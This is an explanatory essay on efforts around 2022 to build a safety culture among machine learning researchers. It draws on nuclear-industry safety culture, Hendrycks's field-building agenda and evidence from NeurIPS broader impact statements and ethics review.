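# Safety culture among machine learning researchers as a way to reduce AI risk

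## What is a safety culture, and who are machine learning researchers?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers train a system on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Around 2022, some people who worked on the dangers of AI argued that machine learning researchers gave safety too little weight, and that changing the researchers' shared habits and expectations was one of the better ways to make AI safe. They set up courses, workshops and prizes to create a safety culture, a term from the nuclear industry for shared attitudes, norms and habits that give safety real weight in a group's everyday work. Efforts like these, which bring people, money and institutions into a research field, are called field-building.

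### From Chernobyl to a definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The panel used the term again in a 1988 statement of basic principles but left its meaning open, and for some years people in the industry used it without agreeing on what it covered. INSAG then defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that makes safety an overriding priority, so that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance".

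INSAG divided safety culture into two parts. Managers provide a framework: a policy that puts safety above production schedules, clear responsibilities, enough staff and money, and rewards that do not depend on output alone. Individuals must respond to it with a questioning attitude, careful work and open communication. The panel expected every organisation to reply "this is what we do already", so it added pages of questions about things an outsider could check, such as whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety, and how often production interferes with scheduled training. A short list for research organisations covers whether researchers identify the limitations of their results, and whether they watch for and report misuse of their work.

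New information later led the panel, INSAG, to revise part of its account of the accident that had given rise to the term. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) shifted the emphasis from the actions of the operating staff to the faulty design of the reactor's control rods and safety systems. It also described failings in regulation and management across the whole Soviet nuclear industry. These findings fit better with a broad reading of safety culture, which includes designers, managers and regulators, than with one based on conscientious individuals, since conscientious operators could not have redesigned the control rods.

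### What people say, what pays and what people do

Organisations commonly profess one thing and reward another. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) explains this gap with a model from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, which divides culture into three levels, from the surface down. Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as a posted safety policy or the use of protective equipment. Espoused values are what people say they value if someone asks. Basic assumptions are beliefs that members of the group take so much for granted that they rarely discuss them. If a plant espouses safety as a priority but its employees take risks to meet production targets, the working assumption is that targets come first.

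Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, observed that most American organisations profess teamwork yet base pay and incentives on individual performance. He also described how a consultant can get at the deeper layer of a culture by asking a group of workers which rules matter in their job, whether it is ever all right to break one, and why. The workers' reasons are the informative part. Utility workers in New York, for instance, went without safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the glasses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing.

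Schein was sceptical of questionnaires meant to measure culture, because most of them record only how employees feel about their organisation. The same caution applies to surveys of AI researchers. A researcher who tells a pollster that safety deserves more attention has stated an espoused value, but may go on choosing projects as before.

### A profession has no plant manager

INSAG wrote mainly for organisations with someone in charge. A plant's managers can change the bonus scheme, or delay a restart to show that they are serious about safety. Machine learning researchers work for many different universities and companies, so nobody manages them all.

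People in the same line of work can still share norms. In *Occupational Communities*, Van Maanen and Barley (1982) pointed out that students of organisations see a car repairman as an "employee", while someone who spends time with him sees a "mechanic" whose standards come from the trade. They defined an occupational community as a group of people who see themselves as doing the same sort of work, identify with it, share values and norms that apply beyond it, and mix their working and social lives. Members need not live near one another or have the same employer. Conduct that a manager considers deviant may be correct by the occupation's standards, and vice versa.

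An employee may carry professional norms into an AI company that did not choose them, which gives some hope to anyone who wants to influence such companies from outside. But the employee also faces the company's own incentives. Schein observed that executives, engineers and front-line operators hold different assumptions about safety even within one organisation, and that executives attend mostly to finances. He doubted that one could attribute a single set of safety assumptions to a whole company. Doing so for a whole profession is harder still. Van Maanen and Barley noted that even sociologists split into camps whose members rarely cite each other except to attack. Machine learning researchers may likewise form several communities.

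### The research community in 2022

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, whereas researchers in many other sciences publish mainly in journals. The three most prestigious conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A paper at one of these helps a researcher's career about as much as an article in a leading journal does in other fields.

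To get a paper into a conference, authors submit it without their names, and other researchers, also anonymous, read and score it. ICML used this double-blind procedure for all its papers in 2022. At ICLR that year, reviewers scored submissions for correctness and for technical and empirical novelty, among other things. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2022 Venue Overview* lists 3,422 submissions and 1,095 acceptances, or about a third. More senior volunteers, the area chairs, weigh the reviews, and programme chairs oversee the final decisions. The reviewers are unpaid, as the organisers acknowledged in NeurIPS's *Updates from the Program Chairs* (2022). Most of them are authors themselves. Reviewers' shared standards for good work therefore determine much of what is published, and they are the nearest thing the profession has to a management framework.

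Benchmark scores and citation counts matter a great deal in machine learning research. A benchmark is a standard test, usually a fixed collection of data with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare their methods. The best known is ImageNet, an image-recognition challenge. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a neural network to far surpass the previous best results on it, and the field turned towards their approach. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to reduce extreme risks from AI, argued that good benchmarks make a research goal concrete and tractable and draw large numbers of people to it. A citation count is the number of later papers that refer to a piece of work, and employers and funders often treat it as a rough measure of the work's influence.

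NeurIPS's *2022 Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 10,406 reviewers and 15,530 registrations, of which 9,560 were in person. Neither figure is a full count of machine learning researchers. Registrations include people who publish nothing, and many authors do not attend. A fair guess is that the field has an active core in the low tens of thousands.

Counts of papers are a little more reliable, although they also disagree. The fact sheet reports 9,634 full submissions to NeurIPS and 2,905 accepted papers, whereas Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2022 Venue Overview* lists 10,411 submissions and 2,671 acceptances. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview* lists 5,630 submissions and 1,233 acceptances. Together the three conferences received about 19,000 submissions in 2022 and accepted about 5,000. The number of distinct papers was smaller, because authors often submit a rejected paper to the next conference.

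Companies and universities overlap heavily in machine learning research. Google had the most entries in the list of affiliations at ICML 2022, with 242, ahead of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 148, Tsinghua University with 143 and Stanford with 134. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, had another 133. The six general and programme chairs of NeurIPS 2022 included people from Google Research, DeepMind and the biotechnology firm Genentech, and two of the six held both a company post and a university post. A norm that became established at the conferences would reach people inside the firms that were building the largest systems. Those firms also had considerable influence over what people discussed there.

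The community was growing fast. NeurIPS drew 1,354 people in 2010 and 13,000 in 2019. In 2025 its main track received 21,575 submissions, more than twice the 2022 figure, and the chairs had to recruit many first-time area chairs (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). ICLR grew faster still, receiving 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, nearly six times as many as four years earlier (ICLR, 2026). Newcomers learn a group's norms from its existing members. A programme to change the culture that won over a good share of the researchers of 2022 would still have reached only a small share of those publishing in 2026, unless the people it reached passed the norms on.

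### What researchers meant by "safety"

Around 2022, "AI safety research" usually meant research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, as opposed to capabilities research, which aims mainly at making systems able to do more. Hendrycks and Mazeika sorted safety research into four areas, including robustness, monitoring and systemic safety. Robustness research helps systems withstand attackers and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people detect misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour. Systemic safety deals with dangers in a system's surroundings, such as malicious use or poor judgement in the institutions that rely on it.

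Hendrycks and Mazeika's remaining area was alignment, in which they included dishonesty and the pursuit of power. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because designers have to train the system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may score well on the stand-in while defeating its purpose.

Much of this work was motivated by existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The argument about AI is roughly that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system built to accomplish many goals has a reason to acquire them. If the system is more capable than people are, people may be unable to take them back. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that many thought the probability was low, with some estimates in single-digit percentages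 over the next century. They argued that the risk still deserved work because humanity would have no chance to recover from a permanent catastrophe and try again.

Many machine learning researchers worked on safety without accepting, or even having heard, any of that. One of the thirteen outstanding papers at NeurIPS 2022 was a theoretical study of out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those a system was trained on. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme this work counts as monitoring, and it may one day help to detect a dangerous system. A reader with no interest in catastrophe can value the same paper as learning theory, or as a step towards a more reliable medical scanner.

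Definitions of AI safety also differed. A much-cited 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues addressed unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of AI systems, which leaves out deliberate misuse. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what belongs to the field. They favoured defining it as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation. But they argued that people in the field often treated those subjects as marginal and reserved the word "safety" for catastrophic risks or for a branch of safety engineering.

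In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argued that a well-performing AI model is not enough to make its use safe, and is not always necessary either. He drew on a safety engineering tradition that began in aerospace in the 1950s and treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, operators, managers and rules. His example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. Faulty sensors and badly designed automation contributed to the crashes, but investigators in the US House of Representatives also blamed financial pressure to match a rival's aircraft and a culture of concealment inside Boeing.

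So when two researchers said in a survey that "AI safety" mattered, one might have been thinking of a chatbot that insults people and the other of a machine that escapes human control. People also came to dispute whose meaning should prevail.

### Attitudes, norms and incentives

Someone who wants researchers to take safety more seriously can try to change their attitudes, norms or incentives. Attitudes are what individuals believe and care about, such as whether they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Norms are what researchers expect of one another. For example, colleagues may think it normal to spend a year on a safety problem, and reviewers may object when a paper ignores an obvious misuse. Incentives are the rewards and penalties attached to a choice, including publication, jobs, pay and access to computing power.

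Writers differ on whether safety culture includes incentives. INSAG counted rewards as part of the framework that managers must supply. Hendrycks and Mazeika defined safety culture more narrowly, as the attitudes and beliefs of the people who create a system, and listed a field's incentive structure and competitive pressure as separate influences on safety. By their definition, a course could improve a field's safety culture without changing its members' reasons for working on something other than safety.

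In hospitals, attitudes to safety have not always matched behaviour. Schein retold the surgeon Atul Gawande's account of a campaign to make doctors wash their hands more often. The doctors knew why washing mattered, but persuasion and rules had not raised the rate enough. When someone sincerely asked groups of them why they did not wash, they talked about inconvenience and lost time, and one result was the easy-to-use dispensers now found throughout hospitals. Conversely, staff can follow every good practice mechanically, without thinking about what it is meant to prevent, and in 1991 INSAG judged that this was not enough.

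## Why did some people see researchers' culture as a main lever for AI safety?

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that over a third of the machine learning research community should work on safety problems. His comment appeared in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He added that the community should treat AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. By his hand count, about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021 concerned safety. If the share of researchers working on safety was similar, his target would have required it to grow more than fifteenfold.

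The size of the gap depends on what counts as safety. Hendrycks was commenting on a new research agenda of which he was the lead author, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper described twelve problems and rated how neglected each one was. It placed one of them, defending systems against deliberate attack, among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. On a generous definition of safety that includes such work, the field was already considerably closer to the target than 2% suggests.

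### The case for working on a whole profession

Hendrycks and colleagues compared machine learning with bridge building. Nobody asks for a "safe bridge", because everyone assumes a bridge should be safe and engineers design it that way. Machine learning researchers had spent years getting their systems to work, concentrating on accuracy, speed and scale. Now that the systems worked, Hendrycks and colleagues called on the community to create a culture of safety and raise its standards.

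The agenda also gave reasons not to leave safety to the market or the law. Companies often care more about low costs and being first than about having the safest product. The agenda's example, like Dobbe's, was the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators tend to act after a disaster. A large community of safety researchers could help with both problems by making safe designs cheaper, so companies would have less reason to skimp on safety, and by developing good methods, so regulators could set stricter and more practical standards.

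In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that many things influence a complex system's safety, but that for anyone hoping to avoid more accidents, its safety culture is "the most important to fix". They were quoting Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has advised on dangerous technologies in many industries. In a series of essays that year, Hendrycks and a co-author concluded that people worried about AI had to engage the broader machine learning community, including researchers in China.

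Leveson's statement is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and it comes from industries in which identifiable organisations build and run the hazardous equipment. Even if culture is the most important factor inside such an organisation, that conclusion extends to the culture of a profession only if organisations adopt the profession's attitudes.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 ImageNet result, later opened a workshop with much the same aim as these texts. In *Opening Remarks*, he said the organisers wanted to expose mainstream machine learning researchers to ideas in alignment, because the two fields had hardly interacted until quite recently.

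### Why start early, and with so many people?

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that safety work had to begin long before the most dangerous systems existed. They cited a 1984 report on aircraft for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They also cited the internet, which was designed as an academic tool without much thought for security and remains insecure after decades of patches. It also takes time to find the flaws in safety methods. In mathematics, it took eleven years for anyone to find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map.

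The aircraft figure may not carry over well to AI, because an air force keeps the same design for decades, while an AI company trains new models all the time and can change its methods with each one. Hendrycks and his co-author had a better argument, which was that people, datasets and research cultures last longer than machine learning techniques. By 2022, most methods for processing language from before 2018 were almost irrelevant. If more researchers had taken up safety in 2009, they argued, many more professors would have been working on it and recruiting students in 2022.

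Hendrycks wanted thousands of people to work on safety because he thought there were too many problems for the existing specialists. He expected safety to come from small improvements that built up quickly, which "a few card-carrying x-risk [existential risk] researchers with the purest intentions" could not produce alone. Recruiting on this scale might also speed up capabilities research, since many of the recruits would be good at making AI more capable.

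To win these people over, he proposed starting with problems that mattered in both the short and the long term. He argued that if researchers would not deal with existing risks, they would be even less likely to deal with unfamiliar and unprecedented ones. He would attract them with interesting work and reward them with prestige, rather than rely on philosophical arguments about alignment. The agenda did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, because he considered the subject a nonstarter for most academics and many industry researchers. It only hinted at existential risk, or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

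Hendrycks also advised the existing specialists to stop sneering at work on near-term problems and to welcome capable researchers who did not subscribe to effective altruism. Much of the early interest in AI risk had come from this movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

Hendrycks and his co-author acknowledged a weakness in this approach. Researchers who take up a problem for its own sake may drift towards versions of it that have little to do with catastrophe. They wanted people who cared about existential risk, including grantmakers, to keep the research relevant to it. The plan therefore still relied on a small committed group, although that group would no longer do most of the work. They also did not think that safety could become a norm at once. Researchers first needed clear problems, money and ways to measure progress, and workshops and prizes were meant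 to help provide these.

### From a researcher's attitudes to a finished system

Together, the claims in these texts form an argument for how a change in researchers' attitudes would make a powerful AI system safer, though none of the texts sets it out step by step. Researchers who care about safety choose different problems, which changes what reviewers reward and what students learn. The students then take these norms into companies, where the norms affect how the companies build their most powerful systems.

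A researcher who comes to care about safety must also be free to work on it. Established academics often are, and money is not their only motive. Several of the field's most famous members kept their university posts when companies would have paid for more of their time. Doctoral students have less choice because they usually work on whatever their advisers have grants for, so a course that convinces a student may not affect the student's research for years. Hendrycks's method partly avoids this difficulty by offering attractive problems instead of trying to change beliefs. But someone who takes up a problem because it is interesting may drop it when a more interesting one appears.

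Because authors review one another's papers, a change in what researchers work on should eventually change what they approve of. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected good research to set precedents, which would become standard practice as they held up over time. A rough calculation shows why the number of reviewers who care about safety matters. Suppose a conference assigns three reviewers to each paper at random. If 2% of reviewers care about safety, about 6% of papers get at least one who does. If a third of reviewers care, that figure rises to about 70%, and most authors have to expect a question about safety.

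Real conferences, however, match papers to reviewers by subject, so safety papers would tend to go to safety researchers. Machine learning might then acquire a thriving safety subfield without any change in how the rest of the community judges its own work. Even if a third of researchers worked on safety, the other two thirds could still consider it somebody else's job, whereas bridge engineers treat safety as part of their own.

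Companies recruit heavily from the research community, but it is less clear whether those recruits change the companies or adapt to them. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) reports interviews with practitioners about hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm. One consultant complained that some organisations did such analysis mainly to placate newer talent, rather than as a lasting way to manage risk. This one complaint does not show how common the practice is. If it is accurate, employers do notice what new recruits expect of them, as the argument requires, but they can satisfy those expectations with analysis done mostly for show.

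Another interviewee, a systems engineer, was frustrated that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they did not think the systems engineers were "technical enough". This counts in favour of Hendrycks's plan, since colleagues would find it harder to dismiss a safety specialist with a strong record at the main machine learning conferences.

Finally, the norms have to affect decisions about the AI systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, warns against treating a safety culture as a component that one can install with predictable effects. In this account, a culture influences which precautions people think of and regard as legitimate, but does not prevent accidents by itself. For example, it can allow a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it. By analogy, someone at a company full of safety-minded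 researchers could object to a model's release without being thought disloyal. Whether the objection succeeded would still depend on who had the authority to decide and how much money was at stake.

Some evidence suggests that such norms have not reached far into company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which twelve AI companies describe how they will manage severe risks from their most advanced models, so it measures the companies' stated values rather than their practice. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for risk culture. The chip maker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for commitments such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs.

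A chain of four uncertain steps is less reliable than any one of them. If each step had a 70% chance of working, independently of the others, all four would work only about 24% of the time. However, some of the benefit does not depend on all four steps. If a university group publishes a cheap and effective way to detect misuse of a model, every company can adopt it more easily, even if nobody there has changed their attitude to safety. Hendrycks expected a larger community both to lower the cost of safety methods and to make people more inclined to adopt them. Only the second effect requires a change in culture, since more safety research is enough to lower the cost. An increase in the number of safety papers is therefore not enough to show that the culture has changed.

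### Theorists, executives and regulators

Many people who shared Hendrycks's concern about AI saw a different main lever. Some hoped for a technical breakthrough by a small group. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley gave the best reason to doubt that ordinary research would be enough. He thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But they would have to get it right "on the first critical try", because a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody to try again.

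In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky used an example from machine learning to show how slowly scientists find even simple answers. Each artificial neuron in a network uses a formula to turn its input into an output. For the first decades of the field, most networks used a formula called the sigmoid, and researchers took decades to discover, validate and popularise a better one, the ReLU. If alignment also has simple and robust solutions, researchers may well not have found them when they are first needed.

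If Yudkowsky is right, thousands of extra researchers making partial improvements might achieve little, and a few exceptional theorists with time to think could be a better investment. But he was not confident that anyone would succeed. In its index to a series of debates in late 2021, MIRI summarizes his view of the situation as "incredibly grim".

Hendrycks and Mazeika instead measured reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If existential catastrophes strike at random, at a constant average rate, each extra nine makes a catastrophe ten times less likely in any given period, and civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. They admitted that this model was simplistic, but under such assumptions gradual improvements by many people are well worth having.

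The disagreement is largely about how AI systems would fail. Random faults do less harm as they become rarer, but a hostile system that is cleverer than its makers might search for any that remain, so even one could be as dangerous as many. Timing also matters, because a strategy that begins with doctoral students needs a decade or more to put them in senior positions. It therefore suits people who expect dangerous systems to arrive late.

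The case for concentrating on company leaders is that few people make the important decisions. By 2022, only a small number of organisations could afford experiments with the most advanced systems. Their leaders could fund a safety team, delay a release or change what earned a promotion, and nobody had comparable power over the profession. In one version of this view, a company with good motives should race ahead and build powerful AI before its less careful rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it highly dubious that anyone could count on keeping a large lead, and suggested that the same resources might do more good in safety research. Their objection does not apply to the more modest claim that someone will run the leading company and it should be someone careful.

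Hendrycks and his co-author accepted part of this view. They expected a very small number of people to set the direction of research on the most advanced systems, and they wanted more of the top researchers to take safety seriously. Their own figures show how unequal influence is within the field. Among about 26,000 researchers who had been first author of a paper at a leading conference between 2016 and 2020, the most cited 1% received 35.5% of the citations to such papers. Persuading those 260 or so people might do more than persuading several thousand others, so aiming for a third of the whole community seems rather imprecise.

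Regulation has an advantage over changing attitudes because it also binds people who disagree. A careful company that holds back a product loses ground to a careless one, unless the law requires the same care of both. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that robust safety rules almost always come after a catastrophe, and quoted the aviation saying that regulations are "written in blood". Such rules can prevent a second disaster, but they come too late if the first one is permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected companies to lobby against regulation, and governments to hesitate for fear of falling behind other countries. These are good reasons not to rely on regulation alone, but commercial and international rivalry could weaken a safety culture just as easily.

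Research and regulation can also support each other. Hendrycks and Mazeika quoted the economist Milton Friedman's remark that the actions people take in a crisis "depend on the ideas that are lying around". They hoped, for instance, that methods for detecting unusual inputs or behaviour would be simple and reliable enough to include in regulation when a crisis came. On this view, a large safety research community might be most useful just after a serious accident, when regulators need a method they can require and have no time to develop one.

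## What did machine learning research reward, and did conference rules on harm change it?

Hendrycks's plan depended on reviewers coming to reward safety work. Published papers are better evidence of what reviewers rewarded around 2022 than surveys are, because authors trying to win reviewers over claim the merits they expect reviewers to value.

### The merits that authors claimed

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 to find out what those merits were. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and recorded a value whenever the paper presented a property such as speed or accuracy as desirable. They started with a few ethical principles from earlier literature and added other values as they found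 them, annotating more than 3,500 sentences. They also noted how each paper justified its project, whether it mentioned possible harm, and who employed and funded its authors.

Authors appealed to performance, meaning how well a method scores on a measure such as accuracy, in 96% of the papers. The next most common appeals were to generalisation to new data and tasks (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). The team looked specifically for ethical principles but found no mention of autonomy, justice or respect for persons in any paper.

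Authors did not mention possible harm in 98 of the 100 papers, including some on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video. They mentioned it briefly in one paper and discussed it in another. In 68% of the papers they mentioned no societal need, and in only 4% did they argue rigorously that their work would help to meet one.

Deciding whether a sentence promotes a value takes judgement. Two team members annotated each of 40 papers and agreed on 87% of their judgements about values, but their agreement score, corrected for chance, was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect. They agreed more closely on whether authors had discussed harm, which matters more here.

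The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. The most-cited papers set an example for the field but are not typical of it, and all of these appeared before NeurIPS required authors to discuss harm. A paper can also be useful for safety without mentioning harm. Birhane and colleagues quote, as an example of performance, a sentence from a paper on systems that stay accurate under deliberate attack, a problem that Hendrycks and colleagues counted as safety. Researchers working on that problem had a score they could improve, and the field rewarded the paper with citations. Hendrycks wanted to create more safety problems like that.

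### Benchmarks, novelty and deadlines

Authors usually demonstrate performance by beating earlier methods on a benchmark. According to Birhane and colleagues, some reviewers regard a new best score as noteworthy, or even as necessary for acceptance. A score also helps unpaid reviewers with many papers to read, because they can judge it quickly. A researcher who shows that a popular method fails in rare but dangerous conditions may have no comparable score to report, unless a benchmark for that kind of failure already exists. In the most-cited papers, authors used even general words such as "success" and "progress" to mean better accuracy rather than greater safety.

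The pursuit of performance also favours larger models. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out that a higher score often requires one. Even authors who praised efficiency mostly did so because it allowed them to train bigger models or use more data with the same resources. Authors valued the ability to manage with few resources in only 15% of the papers where they valued efficiency.

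Valuing novelty both helps and hinders safety work. A researcher who is the first to describe a hazard has something new to publish. But the most-cited papers mostly emphasised new methods and new theoretical results, and few emphasised applying a known method in a new area. They rarely criticised the datasets or goals of earlier papers, and the same datasets stayed in use for years or even decades. Birhane and colleagues argue that reviewers do not consider work novel if it exposes or repairs faults in existing datasets. If so, patiently checking other people's systems does little for a researcher's career, even though safety requires a great deal of it.

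The evidence on speed is thinner. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers under tight conference deadlines will probably improve a paper rather than think about its consequences if they have to choose, because improving it is what gets it accepted. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement, and it applies to any slow work that reviewers do not ask for.

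### The pull of company jobs

Companies contributed to a growing share of the field's most influential work. Birhane and colleagues found that 24% of the most-cited papers from 2008 and 2009 had an author who worked for a company, compared with 55% of those from 2018 and 2019. The share with an author from a large technology firm such as Google or Microsoft rose from 13% to 47%. Of the later papers, 79% had either a company author or company funding. Companies were less prominent in the field as a whole. An automated count by other researchers found that 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019 had a company author.

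Birhane and colleagues think it is no coincidence that the field prizes performance, scale and efficiency, which suit large firms. Their data are consistent with that view but do not show that the firms caused the field to prize these things. Companies can afford to hire productive researchers and give them a lot of computing power, and those researchers might have written highly cited papers anyway. Authors also cared about performance in 2008 and 2009, when far fewer of them worked for companies.

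These figures don't measure what companies look for in recruits. But a doctoral student who wants a job at one of these firms will probably try to publish the kind of paper its researchers publish. Once hired, the student may find it harder to write frankly about harm. Prunkl and colleagues noted that employers have commercial and legal reasons to play down some risks, and that researchers may respond by writing about minor ones.

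### The rule of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS tried to change one of these norms by requiring every author to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's ethical aspects and possible consequences for society, both positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. In 2018, a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht had already proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the bad effects of their work as well as the good ones. Most researchers in a 2019 survey had also favoured some review of harms before publication.

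In other fields, university ethics boards usually examine research on human subjects before it starts, mainly for its direct effects on those subjects. NeurIPS instead asked almost all authors about the distant effects of their work after they had finished it. By then, a researcher who discovered a serious problem could describe it but had little chance to choose a different project.

Authors also had little reason to put much effort into the statement. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but might reject one on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) observed in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that this left the statement's role unclear. In a separate process, reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical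 reviews to ethics advisers. The organisers accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data, and rejected four.

### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. In 10% of the papers the authors effectively opted out, sometimes with just the words "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. The OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3 had a statement of 4,337 words on misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of its authors had worked mainly on those questions. Its thorough account of possible harm did not prevent it from winning one of the conference's best paper awards.

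In a survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, the great majority said they had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Many regarded it as a burden. However, 16% had asked someone else for help, and some who supported the requirement said thinking it through was the most valuable part.

Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative words per statement. They called the count a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit to medicine without using any such word. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and saw the same tendency. Some authors left out negative consequences or denied that there were any, and others added a short caveat at the end. For example, one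 team described the advantages of its method for training software agents, then said that the military might use such methods too.

Authors discussed efficiency in 30% of the 300 statements, bias and fairness in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. They discussed the environment in 10%, and jobs and misinformation, including fake images, in 6% each. In 64% of the statements, they named someone the work might affect, though often in terms as vague as "healthcare".

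Nanayakkara and colleagues identified eleven types of impact, and none was a loss of human control over AI. A few authors may have mentioned it, but not enough to form a theme. The statements are therefore evidence about whether a conference can get researchers to consider harm in general, but only weak evidence about their interest in existential risk. Many of the technical virtues that Birhane and colleagues had found also appeared in the statements, now presented as benefits to society. Authors who had made an algorithm faster often wrote that greater efficiency was good, without explaining who would benefit.

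Even so, the rule made a visible difference. Ashurst and colleagues found an explicit word for something negative in 80% of the statements, whereas the most-cited papers of earlier years almost never mentioned harm. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but the choice of papers alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### When the statement became optional

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The chairs of the 2021 conference said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. The chairs introduced a checklist of questions for authors on reproducibility, research ethics and other matters, including whether they had discussed any potential negative impact on society. The organisers encouraged such a discussion but did not reject papers for lacking one.

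Far fewer authors wrote an impact statement in 2021 than in 2020. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 papers, or 32.9% (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, 2022). In 2020, 90% of authors wrote more than an opt-out. The median length of statements in the main text also fell, to 113 words.

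A search for set phrases can miss discussions that are worded differently. Liu and colleagues checked this by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers that the search had passed over, and found no discussion of societal impact. With a sample that small, the search could still have missed discussions in up to about 22% of those papers, by the usual statistical standard. Even then, the share with a statement would rise only to 48%, not much more than half the 2020 figure.

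Making the discussion optional may not explain the whole drop, because NeurIPS made other changes at the same time. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, and although authors got one extra page, they could fill it with more results. NeurIPS also stopped asking about benefits, which many authors had found the easiest part to write.

Even the authors who still wrote a statement in 2021 rarely proposed a way to reduce the harm. Liu and colleagues read 231 of these statements and found that authors proposed one in 11% and had put one into practice in 2%. Many placed the problem outside their control by warning of malicious users, telling practitioners to take care, or pointing out that every other paper in their area had the same drawbacks. Such remarks are often true, since the inventor of a general method cannot foresee all its uses, but if every author in an area makes them, nobody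 takes responsibility for the area.

### Ethics review

NeurIPS made its ethics review more demanding the same year it relaxed the rule on statements. The conference could now reject a paper on ethical grounds, and it recruited 105 ethics reviewers from many disciplines. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), who ran the process, described its purpose as "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions for ethics review. The chairs rejected one paper and made acceptance conditional on changes for eight others, all of which they eventually accepted.

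Officially, the chairs rejected only one of more than nine thousand submissions on ethical grounds. INSAG recommended using checkable facts of this kind as evidence about a safety culture. But the chairs accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, so ethical concerns may have contributed to rejections that the official count leaves out. Reviewers may also have been quicker to flag papers they already disliked. Bengio and colleagues reported that some reviewers had flagged papers simply for presenting their results badly.

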